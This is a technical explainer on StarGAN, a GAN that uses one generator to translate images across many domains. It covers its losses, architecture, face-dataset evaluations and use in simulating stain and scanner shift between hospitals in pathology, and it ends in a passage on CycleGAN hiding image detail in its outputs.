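# StarGAN and multi-domain image translation: one generator for many domains, and its use in simulating dataset shift

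## Image domains, translation without pairs, and dataset shift

StarGAN is a neural network for image-to-image translation, which changes one aspect of a picture, such as the hair colour of a face, and leaves the rest as it was. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *StarGAN*, using photographs of faces. Earlier networks converted images between two groups, such as black-haired and blond people, whereas StarGAN covers several groups with one network. It learns without needing pictures of the same person in two versions. Researchers have since used it to simulate how an image from one hospital, scanner or other source would have looked had it come from another.

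A tumour classifier can be much less accurate on slides from a hospital it was not trained on. Pathologists check whether breast cancer has spread by examining thin slices of lymph node stained with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin. *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for testing models on unfamiliar data, includes such slides from five hospitals, cut into patches of 96 by 96 pixels, and models must decide whether each patch contains tumour. Standard models trained on some of the hospitals correctly classified 93.2% of new patches from those hospitals, but only 70.3% of patches from outside them. Half the patches show tumour, so random guessing would score 50%. Accuracy varied considerably between training runs (standard deviations of 5.2 and 6.4 points), and part of the gap may exist because the outside slides are harder for any model to classify.

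Much larger models have the same weakness to varying degrees. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) compared ten foundation models, networks pretrained on large numbers of slides for reuse in many tasks, and found that their robustness to a change of medical centre varied widely. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) measured this robustness in seven such models. For each patch, the researchers found the patches that the model represents most similarly. Among these neighbours, they counted those of the same tissue class from another centre and those of another class from the same centre. The robustness index is the first count divided by the sum of the two. It ranged from 0.470 to 0.861, and a value below 0.5 means that the model groups these patches more by centre than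 by tissue.

Colour causes much of the trouble. The five hospitals all use the same stain, but *Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision Foundation Models for Healthcare* (2025) notes that small differences in the dye and procedure give each hospital's patches a slightly different colour. Measuring this effect directly would ideally involve the same slide from two laboratories, which the five-hospital collection doesn't have. The closest substitute is PLISM, a purpose-built dataset that *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* uses for training. Its 91 slide images cover 46 types of human tissue, 13 staining protocols and seven slide scanners. All seven scanners can scan the same slice of tissue, but the 13 stains had to be applied to neighbouring slices, which have the same architecture but not exactly the same cells.

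### Generative adversarial networks

StarGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of model that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the training set rather than the generator. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate real images from generated ones, and the generator to produce images that the discriminator rates as real. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, with each improving in response to the other.

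Both networks train on a single quantity:

V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real image, z is the random input, G(z) is the generated image, D is the discriminator's probability and E stands for the average. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs r(x) / (r(x) + g(x)), where r(x) is how common the image x is among real images and g(x) is how common it is among generated ones. If the two distributions coincide, this equals one half for every image, and V equals −log 4. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the lowest V any generator can reach against the best discriminator, and that only a perfect match reaches it. The generator's part of this objective is the adversarial loss. It rewards distribution matching, which means making the generated images, as a whole, statistically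 indistinguishable from the real ones.

The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. Real training alternates small updates to each network and often goes wrong. In mode collapse, the generator produces nearly the same image whatever its input. De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, list this among several persistent problems and add that GAN performance worsens quickly when there are few training images, as is often the case in medicine.

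A plain GAN gives its user no control over what it generates. Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, added that control by feeding a label to both the generator and the discriminator, which is called conditioning. To generate handwritten digits, they used a one-hot vector as the label, a list of ten numbers in which the wanted digit is marked by a one and the rest are zero. Because the discriminator also receives the label, it can learn to reject a realistic 3 when the label is 7. The generated digits followed their labels, but the conditional network scored well below the ordinary GAN on a standard measure of fit (132 against 225), and Mirza and Osindero presented it as a proof of concept. A translation network also conditions on an image, so its output depends on a particular picture as well as on the kind of picture wanted.

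### Translation with and without pairs

Choi and colleagues define an attribute as a meaningful feature of an image, such as hair colour, and an attribute value as one setting of it, such as blond. A translator moves images between domains, and a domain is the set of all images that share an attribute value. Photographs of blond people form one domain and photographs of women another, and many photographs belong to both. For the tissue slides, the attribute is the hospital and its values are the five hospitals, so each hospital's slides form a domain, and these domains do not overlap.

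Image translation is easiest to learn from matched pairs of images. *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (Isola, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) introduced pix2pix, which learns from pairs such as an aerial photograph and the street map of the same place. Its generator receives the input image and is trained with an adversarial loss plus the L1 distance, the sum of absolute pixel differences between the output and the correct answer. Training with distance alone gives blurry pictures, because an output between the plausible answers minimises the expected distance, while the adversarial loss alone gives sharp pictures with occasional artefacts. To compare them, the researchers generated street scenes from maps of labelled regions and ran a recognition program on the results. The program labelled 42% of pixels correctly when training had used distance alone, 57% with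 the adversarial loss alone and 66% with both, compared with 80% for real photographs.

In another variant of that experiment, the discriminator had no access to the input and training used no distance term. The score fell to 22%, and the generator produced almost the same street scene for every input. Nothing in that training penalised an output for failing to correspond to its input.

Unpaired translation has no correct outputs to measure a distance to. In *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) trained a translator between two unordered collections, such as photographs of horses and photographs of zebras. Pairs of this kind are expensive to collect, and it is unclear what the right zebra for a given horse would be. An adversarial loss can make the outputs look like zebras, but infinitely many mappings satisfy it.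 A powerful enough network could match inputs to target images at random and still reproduce the target distribution exactly. With tissue slides, such a network could turn a patient's slide into a flawless image in the other hospital's colours that shows someone else's tissue.

Their remedy, CycleGAN, trains two generators together. G translates from domain X to domain Y and F translates back, and each domain has a discriminator of its own. Zhu and colleagues reasoned from language: a sentence that goes from English into French and back into English should come out as it went in. The cycle-consistency loss penalises any departure from this:

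E[‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁] + E[‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁]

The double bars with the subscript 1 again denote the L1 distance, now between an image and its reconstruction after the round trip, so the loss needs no pairs. Training gives this loss ten times the weight of the adversarial losses. Zhu and colleagues found that good results required both kinds of loss, with the round trip checked in both directions. The penalty narrows the choice of mappings, in the hope that translation preserves the content of the image, meaning whatever should stay the same when the domain changes.

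CycleGAN translates between two domains, so translating among k domains takes k(k − 1) generators, one for each ordered pair. Four hair colours need 12 generators. Five hospitals need 20, or ten separate CycleGANs with two generators and two discriminators each. A recent robustness benchmark for pathology models covers 34 medical centres, which would need 1,122 generators. With five hospitals, each CycleGAN also learns from only two of them and can't use data from the other three. Yet much of what a translator must learn is common to all domains, as Choi and colleagues point out for the shapes of faces. StarGAN replaces the whole set with one generator that receives an image and a target label, a vector that specifies the output's domain. Its training adds a loss for producing an image in the target domain to the adversarial and cycle-consistency losses.

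### Kinds of dataset shift

The drop in accuracy at a new hospital is an example of dataset shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) classify these shifts by whether the change is in the patients' anatomy, the way a machine records it, or the labels. Their scheme separates the image from the real anatomy, which nobody observes directly.

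| Kind of shift | What differs | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate | The mix of images; a given image still calls for the same label | A new disease changes the mix of patients who come for a scan |
| Prevalence (or label) | How common each label is | A model developed on equal numbers of sick and healthy people moves to a screening clinic, where few are sick |
| Population | The patients' anatomy, through age, sex, genetics or habits | Training scans come mostly from older patients, whose brains differ in size and appearance |
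| Acquisition | How anatomy becomes an image | A research scanner with a 3-tesla magnet gives way to a 1.5-tesla clinical one |
| Annotation | Which label people give to the same image | Senior radiologists labelled the training scans and trainees label the new ones |
| Manifestation | How a disease shows itself in the body | A new variant of an infection leaves different marks on the lungs |

These types of shift need different remedies. If only prevalence has changed and the new rates are known, reweighting the training examples corrects for it. Annotation shift may require people to relabel images. Castro and colleagues see no way to correct manifestation shift without strong assumptions about what changed. Image translation is a natural fit for acquisition shift, because the image's appearance changes while the anatomy and diagnosis stay the same.

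Papers use these terms less consistently than the table suggests. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) and *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) both count a change of scanner as covariate shift, whereas Castro and colleagues equate that term roughly with population shift and treat acquisition shift separately. A separate category seems safer, because covariate shift assumes that identical images should have the same label everywhere, and staining can break that assumption. If normal tissue from one laboratory stains the same shade as a tumour from another, the same pixels can correspond to different diagnoses.

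Real cases also mix kinds of shift. The five-hospital collection has equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, which removes any prevalence shift, but the hospitals still differ in their patients, staining and scanning. *WILDS* cites earlier work on similar slides suggesting that staining matters most, but a translator trained on two hospitals' images learns whatever differs between them, whether it comes from the patients or from the staining and scanning.

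### Reasons to simulate a shift

When a model begins to fail at a new site, its operator first needs to know what is different there. Kulinski and Inouye (2023), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, observe that most research stops at detecting a shift and leaves the rest to the operator. The usual next step for tabular data is to compare averages, but this reveals little about images. They propose showing the operator pairs of images, each an original beside its translation into the new domain. The operator can then work out the nature of the shift by looking for what tends to change and what tends to stay the same across many pairs. This takes the operator more effort than reading a numerical summary, and the pairs are informative only if each translation is a reasonably accurate picture of the domain counterfactual, the image that the same tissue would have produced at the other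 hospital.

Developers might also train a classifier on the simulated images to make it robust to the shift. In *WILDS*, three methods that use domain labels to improve robustness scored 59.5%, 64.2% and 68.4% on the new hospital, all below the 70.3% from ordinary training. Matched images seem more promising. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, training seven foundation models to give matching PLISM patches similar representations raised the robustness index of every model, to between 0.836 and 0.909. Most hospitals have no matched slides, but translation might supply a substitute. Osuala, Kushibar and colleagues (2022) hypothesised in *Data Synthesis and Adversarial Networks* that GANs could generate much of the variety that robust cancer-imaging models need. Each translated patch would keep its original's label, which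 would be wrong if the translation had removed the tumour.

The remaining use is testing before deployment. Images from a new clinic normally arrive without confirmed diagnoses, which, as Castro and colleagues note, makes a model's accuracy there difficult or impossible to measure. Simulated images come with labels, so a model can be scored on them. *RadEdit* (2023) stress-tests models this way, using a diffusion model rather than a GAN to edit medical images so that they imitate acquisition, manifestation and population shifts. A classifier that fails on such images may have a real weakness, or it may fail because of a flaw in the simulation that does not occur in real images.

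## How StarGAN trains one generator for every translation

Choi and colleagues train StarGAN's generator, G, together with a single discriminator, D. The discriminator takes an image without a label and has two outputs, which estimate how real the image looks and which domain it seems to come from. The five-hospital tumour benchmark can serve as an example, with its patches enlarged to 128 by 128 pixels, the size of the face photographs in the original experiments.

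### One training step

Each step starts with an image x and its label c′ from the training set. For a patch from the second hospital, c′ is the one-hot vector (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). The training program then draws a target label c at random, for example (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) for the fourth hospital. In Choi and colleagues' published code, the targets are the labels of the current batch in shuffled order, so common domains are also common targets, and an image can be assigned its own domain. With five equally common hospitals and batches of 16, a patch gets its own label back with probability 1/16. Otherwise it gets another patch's label, which is for the same hospital one time in five. A quarter of the translations in training are therefore same-domain translations, which should leave the image unchanged.

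The generator is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across a grid of pixels. A list of five numbers has no height or width, so StarGAN copies each number across its own plane of 128 by 128 positions. In the example, the fourth plane contains only ones and the other four contain only zeros. StarGAN stacks the five planes behind the image's red, green and blue channels, so the input has 3 + 5 = 8 channels. The output, G(x, c), is a colour image with three channels.

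The discriminator then receives G(x, c) without any label. Its first output, D_src, rates how real the patch looks. Its second, D_cls, assigns a probability to each of the five hospitals, and the generator's loss falls as the fourth hospital's probability rises.

The generator then runs again on its own output, with the original label c′. The result, G(G(x, c), c′), should match x. Unlike CycleGAN, StarGAN uses the same generator in both directions.

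The generator never receives the domain label of its input image. On the first pass it receives only the image and the target label, so it must infer from the pixels what to change. On the return pass it receives c′ as the new target, but not c. A user can therefore translate a slide of unknown origin.

The missing source label may also cause unwanted changes. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *STGAN*, gave StarGAN target labels that matched the photographs' existing labels, so the correct output was the original photograph. In their examples from StarGAN and a similar network, AttGAN, blond hair became blonder and a woman's hair changed length. They attribute this partly to using the full target label, and propose giving the generator the target label minus the source label instead. That difference is all zeros when nothing should change, but computing it requires the source label.

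### What each loss is for

The adversarial loss is the ordinary GAN objective, with a translated image in place of one made from random numbers:

L_adv = E[log D_src(x)] + E[log(1 − D_src(G(x, c)))]

Because D_src does not depend on the target label, it can only test whether G(x, c) looks like a patch from any of the five hospitals. A generator that returned every patch unchanged would pass this test, since its outputs would be real patches. It would also have no reconstruction error, since translating a patch to another hospital and back would return the original.

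The domain classification loss rules out that solution. *CerfGAN*, a competing design from 2018, gives the same account of the classifier: *CerfGAN* (2018) describes it as StarGAN's means of forcing a translation to happen. The loss has two versions, one for each network:

L_cls(real) = E[−log D_cls(c′ | x)]

L_cls(generated) = E[−log D_cls(c | G(x, c))]

The first classification loss trains the discriminator to recognise which hospital a real patch came from. The second trains the generator to produce patches that the discriminator assigns to the target hospital. Suppose the target is the fourth hospital. If D_cls gives it a probability of 0.9 for a generated patch, the generator's classification loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.11. If the probability is 0.2, equivalent to an even guess among five hospitals, the loss is about 1.61.

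*Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs* (Odena, Olah and Shlens, 2016) introduced this kind of discriminator, with a second output for the class. Odena and colleagues trained the classifier on both real and generated images, whereas Choi and colleagues train theirs only on real ones. Everything the classifier learns about a hospital therefore comes from real slides.

The classifier can use any feature that separates the domains, including features that nobody meant to change. *Show, Attend and Translate* (2018) tested a trained StarGAN by setting the label for male to values outside the normal 0 or 1. A value of −1 produced over-saturated faces, and 2 produced under-saturated ones. The researchers conjectured that StarGAN had wrongly linked the label to colour saturation. Colour is a large part of the real difference between slides from different hospitals, so a change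 in saturation may be correct there.

Outputs can also be classified correctly without covering the full variety of the target domain. *CerfGAN* argues that StarGAN therefore works when domains differ in one respect, such as hair colour, and fails on more varied ones, such as photographs of building façades and label maps of their parts. Tissue patches that differ mainly in staining are closer to the hair-colour case.

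Neither loss ties the output to the particular patient's tissue, so StarGAN adds the cycle-consistency loss:

L_rec = E[‖x − G(G(x, c), c′)‖₁]

StarGAN needs only one cycle-consistency term, while CycleGAN needs two, because the input image x and target label c range over all the domains during training. The loss compares the original image with its reconstruction, so it constrains the translated image only indirectly.

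Putting the pieces together gives each network a total to minimise:

L_D = −L_adv + λ_cls L_cls(real)

L_G = L_adv + λ_cls L_cls(generated) + λ_rec L_rec

The minus sign in the first line means that lowering L_D raises L_adv. Choi and colleagues use λ_cls = 1 and λ_rec = 10 in all their experiments. Pixel values in the output run from −1 to 1. An average reconstruction error of 0.05 per pixel value adds 0.5 to the generator's loss, about as much as a classifier output of 0.6 for the target hospital adds. Choi and colleagues report no results with other weights or with any of the losses removed, so their experiments do not show how much each loss contributes.

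### The adversarial loss used in practice

Choi and colleagues introduce the method with the logarithmic loss above, but they trained their networks with a different one. A discriminator that separates real from generated images too well leaves the generator with almost no gradient, the signal that determines how each weight should change. In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) studied a GAN that avoids this problem by replacing the discriminator's probability with a score that can be any number. Training the discriminator pushes the average score of real images as far as possible above that of generated ones.

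For this to work, the score must not change faster than the image does. Under that limit, the largest possible gap between the two averages equals the earth mover's distance (also called the Wasserstein distance). If the generated images were a heap of earth and the real images a heap with a different shape, this distance would be the least work needed to turn the first heap into the second, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it travels. The distance shrinks gradually as the generated images approach the real ones, so even a poor generator gets a useful signal.

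The original Wasserstein GAN enforced the limit crudely, by keeping every weight in the discriminator within a fixed range. Gulrajani and colleagues found that this pushed the discriminator towards overly simple functions, and that gradients exploded or vanished unless they tuned the range with care. Their alternative, the gradient penalty, measures the slope of the score directly. It blends a real and a generated image in random proportions, computes how steeply the score changes at that blend, and penalises any slope other than 1. They chose 1 because the best possible discriminator has that slope almost everywhere on the real and generated images. StarGAN's adversarial loss then becomes:

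L_adv = E[D_src(x)] − E[D_src(G(x, c))] − λ_gp E[(‖∇D_src(x̂)‖₂ − 1)²]

Here x̂ is the blended image, ∇D_src(x̂) is the gradient of the score with respect to the image's pixels, and ‖·‖₂ is the gradient's length. The weight λ_gp is 10, as in Gulrajani and colleagues' experiments. The penalty applies when the discriminator trains. The generator's update uses only the middle term, which rewards translations with high scores.

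The gap in scores equals the earth mover's distance only when the discriminator is optimal, so the discriminator needs more training than the generator. StarGAN follows Gulrajani and colleagues' default of five discriminator updates for each generator update. Its discriminator has no normalisation layers. Gulrajani and colleagues had dropped batch normalisation from theirs because it makes each image's score depend on the other images in the batch, while the penalty is computed for each image separately.

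To test whether the penalty stabilised training, Gulrajani and colleagues trained 200 randomly chosen network designs on small photographs, both with the penalty and with the standard GAN loss. They rated the results by Inception score, which is higher for images that are recognisable and varied. With the penalty, 189 designs scored above 5.0, compared with 42 under the standard loss. Image quality was comparable when both methods used the same design on another dataset, so the main benefit was stability. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, describes a different penalty that pushes the slope at real images towards zero. With a slope of zero there, the generator stops changing once its outputs match the real images.

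### Inside the two networks

StarGAN adapts its generator from CycleGAN's. After an initial layer, two convolutional layers each halve the height and width, from 128 to 64 and then to 32. Six residual blocks follow. Each computes a correction and adds it to its own input, so it can easily pass information through unchanged. Two more layers restore the original size, and a final layer produces the colour image. All layers except the last use instance normalisation, which rescales each channel of each image to a standard average and spread.

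StarGAN's internal representation is, at its smallest, a 32 by 32 grid with 256 numbers at each position. IcGAN, an earlier face-editing network, compresses a photograph into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list. Choi and colleagues conjecture that StarGAN preserves a person's identity better than IcGAN because its grid keeps track of where things are in the picture. This also matters for tissue images, because diagnosis depends partly on how the cells are arranged.

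The discriminator halves the image's width and height six times, which reduces a 128-pixel input to a 2-by-2 grid. One output layer turns this grid into four realism scores, and another turns it into the five hospital probabilities. The layer sizes in Choi and colleagues' appendix imply that each realism score can draw on an area 318 pixels wide, so all four scores depend on the entire image. Their name for the design, PatchGAN, is misleading at this image size because it refers to a discriminator that judges local patches rather than the whole image.

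The two networks together have 53.2 million parameters in the version for facial expressions. According to *SeCGAN* (2021), which builds on StarGAN, the generator accounts for about 8 million. Most of the rest belongs to the discriminator, which a user can discard after training. Adding a sixth hospital would require one more input plane and one more classifier output, about 11,000 extra parameters by the published layer sizes. A set of CycleGANs would need ten more generators and ten more discriminators to connect the new hospital with the other five. Choi and colleagues count 52.6 million parameters for each generator and discriminator pair, so this would add 526 million.

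The generator has no random input, so a given image and target label always produce the same output. De Mitri and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with StarGAN's tendency to change only local areas of an image. A real laboratory would stain the same tissue slightly differently on different days, but StarGAN can produce only one of those results. In *StarGAN v2*, Choi, Uh and colleagues replace the label with style codes that can vary within a domain.

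### Combining datasets that have different labels

Training on several datasets at once is harder when each has labels for different things. Choi and colleagues used two face datasets. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, has labels for attributes such as hair colour, gender and age but none for expressions such as anger or fear. The Radboud Faces Database (RaFD) has labels for expressions but none for hair colour. Translating an image back to its original domain requires the complete original label, which neither dataset has.

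Filling the gaps with zeros does not solve the problem, because zero already means "no". The CelebA label has five yes-or-no values: black hair, blond hair, brown hair, male and young. Five zeros describe an older woman whose hair is none of those colours, and the generator could not distinguish that description from a missing label.

StarGAN resolves the ambiguity with a mask vector, a one-hot vector that marks which dataset's labels are valid. The full label joins the labels of all n datasets and the mask m into one list:

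c̃ = [c₁, …, cₙ, m]

With five CelebA attributes, eight expressions and a two-number mask, the list has 15 entries, and the generator's input grows to 18 channels. The mask is [1, 0] for a request for blond hair and [0, 1] for a request for an angry face. Training alternates between the datasets. For a CelebA photograph, the discriminator's classification loss covers only the CelebA attributes, because the photograph has no expression label. Hospitals could use a mask in the same way if one archive had labels for the scanner and another had labels only for the staining protocol.

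To check that the generator used the mask, Choi and colleagues requested facial expressions with the wrong mask. The generator did not produce the expressions and aged the faces instead. With the mask [1, 0], the five zeros in the CelebA part of the label counted as valid attributes, and a zero for "young" means old. This supports their explanation of the mask, although the evidence is a small set of example pictures. The five zeros also specified changes to hair colour and, for men, gender, but Choi and colleagues report only the ageing.

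The StarGAN paper also compares a model trained on both CelebA and RaFD with one trained on RaFD alone. Both were used to change the expressions of CelebA faces. The jointly trained model produced sharp images, while the RaFD-only model produced blurry ones with grey backgrounds. RaFD consists of studio portraits, so the second model's training data included no celebrity photographs. Image translation models can therefore suffer from dataset shift themselves, and a StarGAN trained on slides from five hospitals might perform just as poorly on slides from a sixth.

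### Votes on celebrity photographs

The original 2017 experiments compared StarGAN with CycleGAN, IcGAN and DIAT. Like CycleGAN, DIAT translates between two domains. It preserves a person's identity by penalising changes in the features that a face-recognition network extracts from the photograph.

In *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) built CelebA from an existing collection of celebrity photographs, and a professional company supplied the labels. The dataset has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, and each photograph is labeled for 40 yes-or-no attributes. Choi and colleagues set aside 2,000 photographs at random for testing and trained on the rest. Each celebrity appears about 20 times on average, so most of the test photographs probably show people who also appear in the training set.

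Some of CelebA's labels are unreliable. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label the same 1,000 photographs. The two disagreed about brown hair in 284 photographs, black hair in 232, youth in 169 and blond hair in 101, but about gender in only 23. Wu and colleagues also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in CelebA, and in 376 of those pairs CelebA's labels for brown hair differed between the two copies. The domains that StarGAN learned from these labels therefore have unclear boundaries, especially for hair colour.

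Choi and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to choose the best of four translations of the same photograph, one from each network. The workers had to consider realism, how well the attribute had changed and whether the person was still recognisable. After screening out careless participants, the study of single changes had 146 workers, and each network received the following shares of the votes:

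| Network | Hair colour | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 66.2% | 39.1% | 70.6% |
| CycleGAN | 20.0% | 16.6% | 13.3% |
| DIAT | 9.3% | 31.4% | 6.9% |
| IcGAN | 4.5% | 12.9% | 9.2% |

StarGAN led by a wide margin for hair colour and age, but for gender it was only 7.7 points ahead of DIAT, a difference Choi and colleagues call marginal. Noisy labels are unlikely to explain the small gap, since gender is one of the attributes annotators agree on most. Each vote combined three criteria, so the results don't show whether DIAT did relatively well by preserving identity or by changing gender convincingly.

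A second study, with 100 workers, covered combinations of changes, such as hair colour and age together. StarGAN received between 47.4% and 61.5% of the votes, and no other network received more than 20.4%. The study's design favoured StarGAN, which can make several changes in one pass. CycleGAN and DIAT had to make them one after another, so each translation started from an image that already contained the flaws of the last. StarGAN's advantage here is real, but it matters less for translating slides between hospitals, because each slide comes from only one hospital and needs only one translation.

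### Recognising expressions

RaFD comes from Radboud University in Nijmegen. Its photographs show 67 people, each trained to pose eight expressions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise, contempt and a neutral face. Each person posed every expression with three gaze directions, and five cameras photographed each pose simultaneously from different angles. Choi and colleagues used three of the angles, which gives 67 × 8 × 3 × 3 = 4,824 photographs.

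Choi et al. replaced human votes with an automatic measure. They first trained a separate network to recognise expressions, using 90% of the photographs. It reached 99.55% accuracy on the rest. They trained each translation model on the same 90%, used it to turn unseen neutral faces into the other seven expressions, and ran the recognition network on the results. The network misclassified 2.12% of StarGAN's translations, 4.10% of DIAT's, 5.99% of CycleGAN's and 8.07% of IcGAN's.

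The differences involve few photographs. If neutral faces made up an eighth of the test set, there were about 60 of them and about 420 translations per network. StarGAN would have made about 9 errors and CycleGAN about 25. Choi and colleagues report one error rate per network and don't indicate how much it would vary if they repeated the training.

The measure also resembles StarGAN's own training objective. The domain classification loss rewards expressions that a classifier can recognise, and neither CycleGAN nor DIAT trains with such a loss. The recognition network was separate from StarGAN's discriminator, but it was trained on the same photographs and may rely on the same cues. The error rate supports the claim that StarGAN's expressions are the easiest to recognise, which is narrower than Choi and colleagues' conclusion that they are the most realistic. It also doesn't measure whether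 the translated face still looks like the same person, so a translator that replaced every face with one stranger's, with the requested expression, could score perfectly.

StarGAN achieved this result with 53.2 million parameters. Choi and colleagues needed seven DIAT networks of 52.6 million parameters each. For CycleGAN, they needed 14 generator and discriminator pairs of the same size, or 736 million parameters in total. Those 14 pairs translate only between the neutral face and the other seven expressions, in both directions, while StarGAN handles all 56 possible translations from one expression to another.

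### Whether sharing acts as extra data

Choi and colleagues attribute StarGAN's better image quality to training one generator on all the domains together. RaFD has roughly 500 training photographs per expression, so a CycleGAN for neutral and angry faces learns from about 1,000, while StarGAN learns from about 4,000 across all eight expressions. They argue that the additional photographs act as data augmentation, which enlarges a training set with altered copies of its images.

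It is plausible that the extra training data explains StarGAN's lower error rate, but no experiment tests this separately. StarGAN also has a domain classifier that CycleGAN lacks, and the classifier alone might account for the difference. A direct test would be to train StarGAN on neutral and angry faces only, or on all eight expressions with 125 photographs of each. If the extra data caused StarGAN's advantage, that advantage should shrink in both cases.

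A shortage of data is also a weaker explanation for the results on CelebA. A CycleGAN for black and blond hair has tens of thousands of CelebA photographs to learn from, yet StarGAN won the vote on hair colour by a wide margin. Choi and colleagues suggest that StarGAN did better here because learning many translations at once discourages overfitting, in which a network learns peculiarities of its training images that do not apply to new ones. They did not test this separately either.

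Sharing can also do harm. In earlier work by Odena and colleagues, image quality fell when they increased the number of classes without enlarging their network. To generate all 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they trained 100 separate GANs with ten categories each. Those categories include monarch butterflies and grey whales, which have little in common, whereas RaFD's domains all show the same 67 people. Lymph node patches from five hospitals are much more alike than butterflies and whales, so sharing seems more likely to help than to hurt. It might help most at a hospital that can contribute only a few slides.

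### No comparison with a true answer

Neither the votes nor the error rates measure how close a translation is to the correct result. For most of the CelebA changes, this couldn't be measured because there is no photograph of the same moment with, for example, the person's hair in another colour. Zhu and colleagues had evaluated CycleGAN partly on datasets with matched pairs, such as street scenes and maps of their labelled regions, although it was trained without using the pairing.

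RaFD would have allowed a similar check. *Presentation and validation of the Radboud Faces Database* (2010) explains why it is useful to vary expression, gaze and head orientation in every combination while keeping other features of the picture constant. For each neutral face, RaFD therefore has a real photograph of the same person looking angry, with the same gaze and from the same angle. Choi and colleagues could have compared each generated angry face with that photograph, but they report no such comparison. Small head movements between the two photographs would add some error, but the comparison could still have shown whether StarGAN gave people their own angry expression or a generic one.

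## What the training losses do and do not preserve

Of StarGAN's three losses, only the cycle-consistency loss ties a translated image to its original. A low value means that the generator can recover the original from the translated image, but the content may still have moved or become invisible in the translated image.

### A generator that mirrors every image

Suppose a generator G translates patches perfectly between hospitals, and a second generator H does the same but also flips each patch left to right. Then H(x, c) = M(G(x, c)), where M is the flip. H's patches have the correct colours and tissue, but in mirrored positions. Under two assumptions, H still has exactly the same losses as G.

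One assumption is that an image and its mirror image are equally common in each domain of the training data. This holds for StarGAN because Choi and colleagues flip each training image with a probability of 0.5 to add variety. The other is that flipping a patch before translation gives the same result as flipping it afterwards: G(M(x), c) = M(G(x, c)). A translator that only recolours tissue has this property.

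It follows that H's output for a patch x is the same as G's output for the mirrored patch M(x). Since x and M(x) are equally common, G and H produce the same images equally often. Any discriminator will therefore give them the same average realism score and the same average classification loss. The round trip also comes out the same:

H(H(x, c), c′) = M(G(M(G(x, c)), c′)) = M(M(G(G(x, c), c′))) = G(G(x, c), c′)

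The middle step uses the assumption about mirrored images, and the two flips cancel in the last step. H's reconstruction is identical to G's, so the cycle-consistency losses are equal too. A mirrored tissue patch might do little harm to a tumour classifier, but a mirrored chest X-ray would show the heart on the wrong side.

Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, proved a general result of this kind for CycleGAN. A symmetry of the data is a reversible rearrangement of a domain's images that leaves every kind of image as common as before. If a pair of generators has zero loss, combining it with any such symmetry gives another pair with zero loss. Conversely, any two pairs with zero loss differ by exactly one symmetry. CycleGAN has more freedom than StarGAN because its second generator can undo whatever the first one did. For example, the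 first could turn every tissue patch by 90 degrees and the second could turn it back. StarGAN uses the same generator in both directions, so if it always made the same quarter turn, the reconstruction would be upside down.

Moriakov and colleagues also tried the mirror test on brain scans. They trained CycleGAN to translate between two types of magnetic resonance image, T1 and FLAIR, without random flips, though brains are roughly symmetric anyway. When they flipped the network's outputs, the loss rose by only about a fifth, from 0.83 to 1.01. The dataset contains both types of scan for each patient, so they could also compare the T1-to-FLAIR translations with the real FLAIR images. The flip reduced the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of closeness to the true image, from 23.8 to 15.4 decibels, which means the squared error grew about sevenfold.

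In practice, the structure of StarGAN's generator prevents complete mirroring. A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, whereas mirroring moves pixels near the edge much further than pixels near the centre. With the published layer sizes and two convolutions in each residual block, an output pixel depends on an input area about 124 pixels wide, or roughly 62 pixels to either side, but the leftmost column of a mirrored 128-pixel image would have to come from 127 pixels away. Instance normalisation carries information across the whole image, but only through the mean and standard deviation of each channel.

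Other architectures allow larger changes to an image. Moriakov and colleagues trained a CycleGAN to translate between two random samples of the same collection of handwritten digits, where the natural solution is to leave each digit unchanged. Their generator included a fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input, and it learned to swap digits, such as 2s and 6s. They suspect that network architecture is a large part of what usually prevents such swaps. For tissue images, *CycleGAN for virtual stain transfer* (2022) found that a small design choice, the type of normalisation layer, greatly affected how well a model reduced the shift between stains, although the results all looked appealing.

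### Hidden copies of the original

A translated image can also lose visible detail even when everything stays in place. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps, then translated a new photograph into a map and back. The photograph showed black dots on a white roof. The roof was plain grey in the map, yet the dots reappeared in the reconstruction exactly where they had been. A vast number of photographs fit any one map, so the second generator could hardly have reproduced the dots unless they were encoded somewhere in the map.

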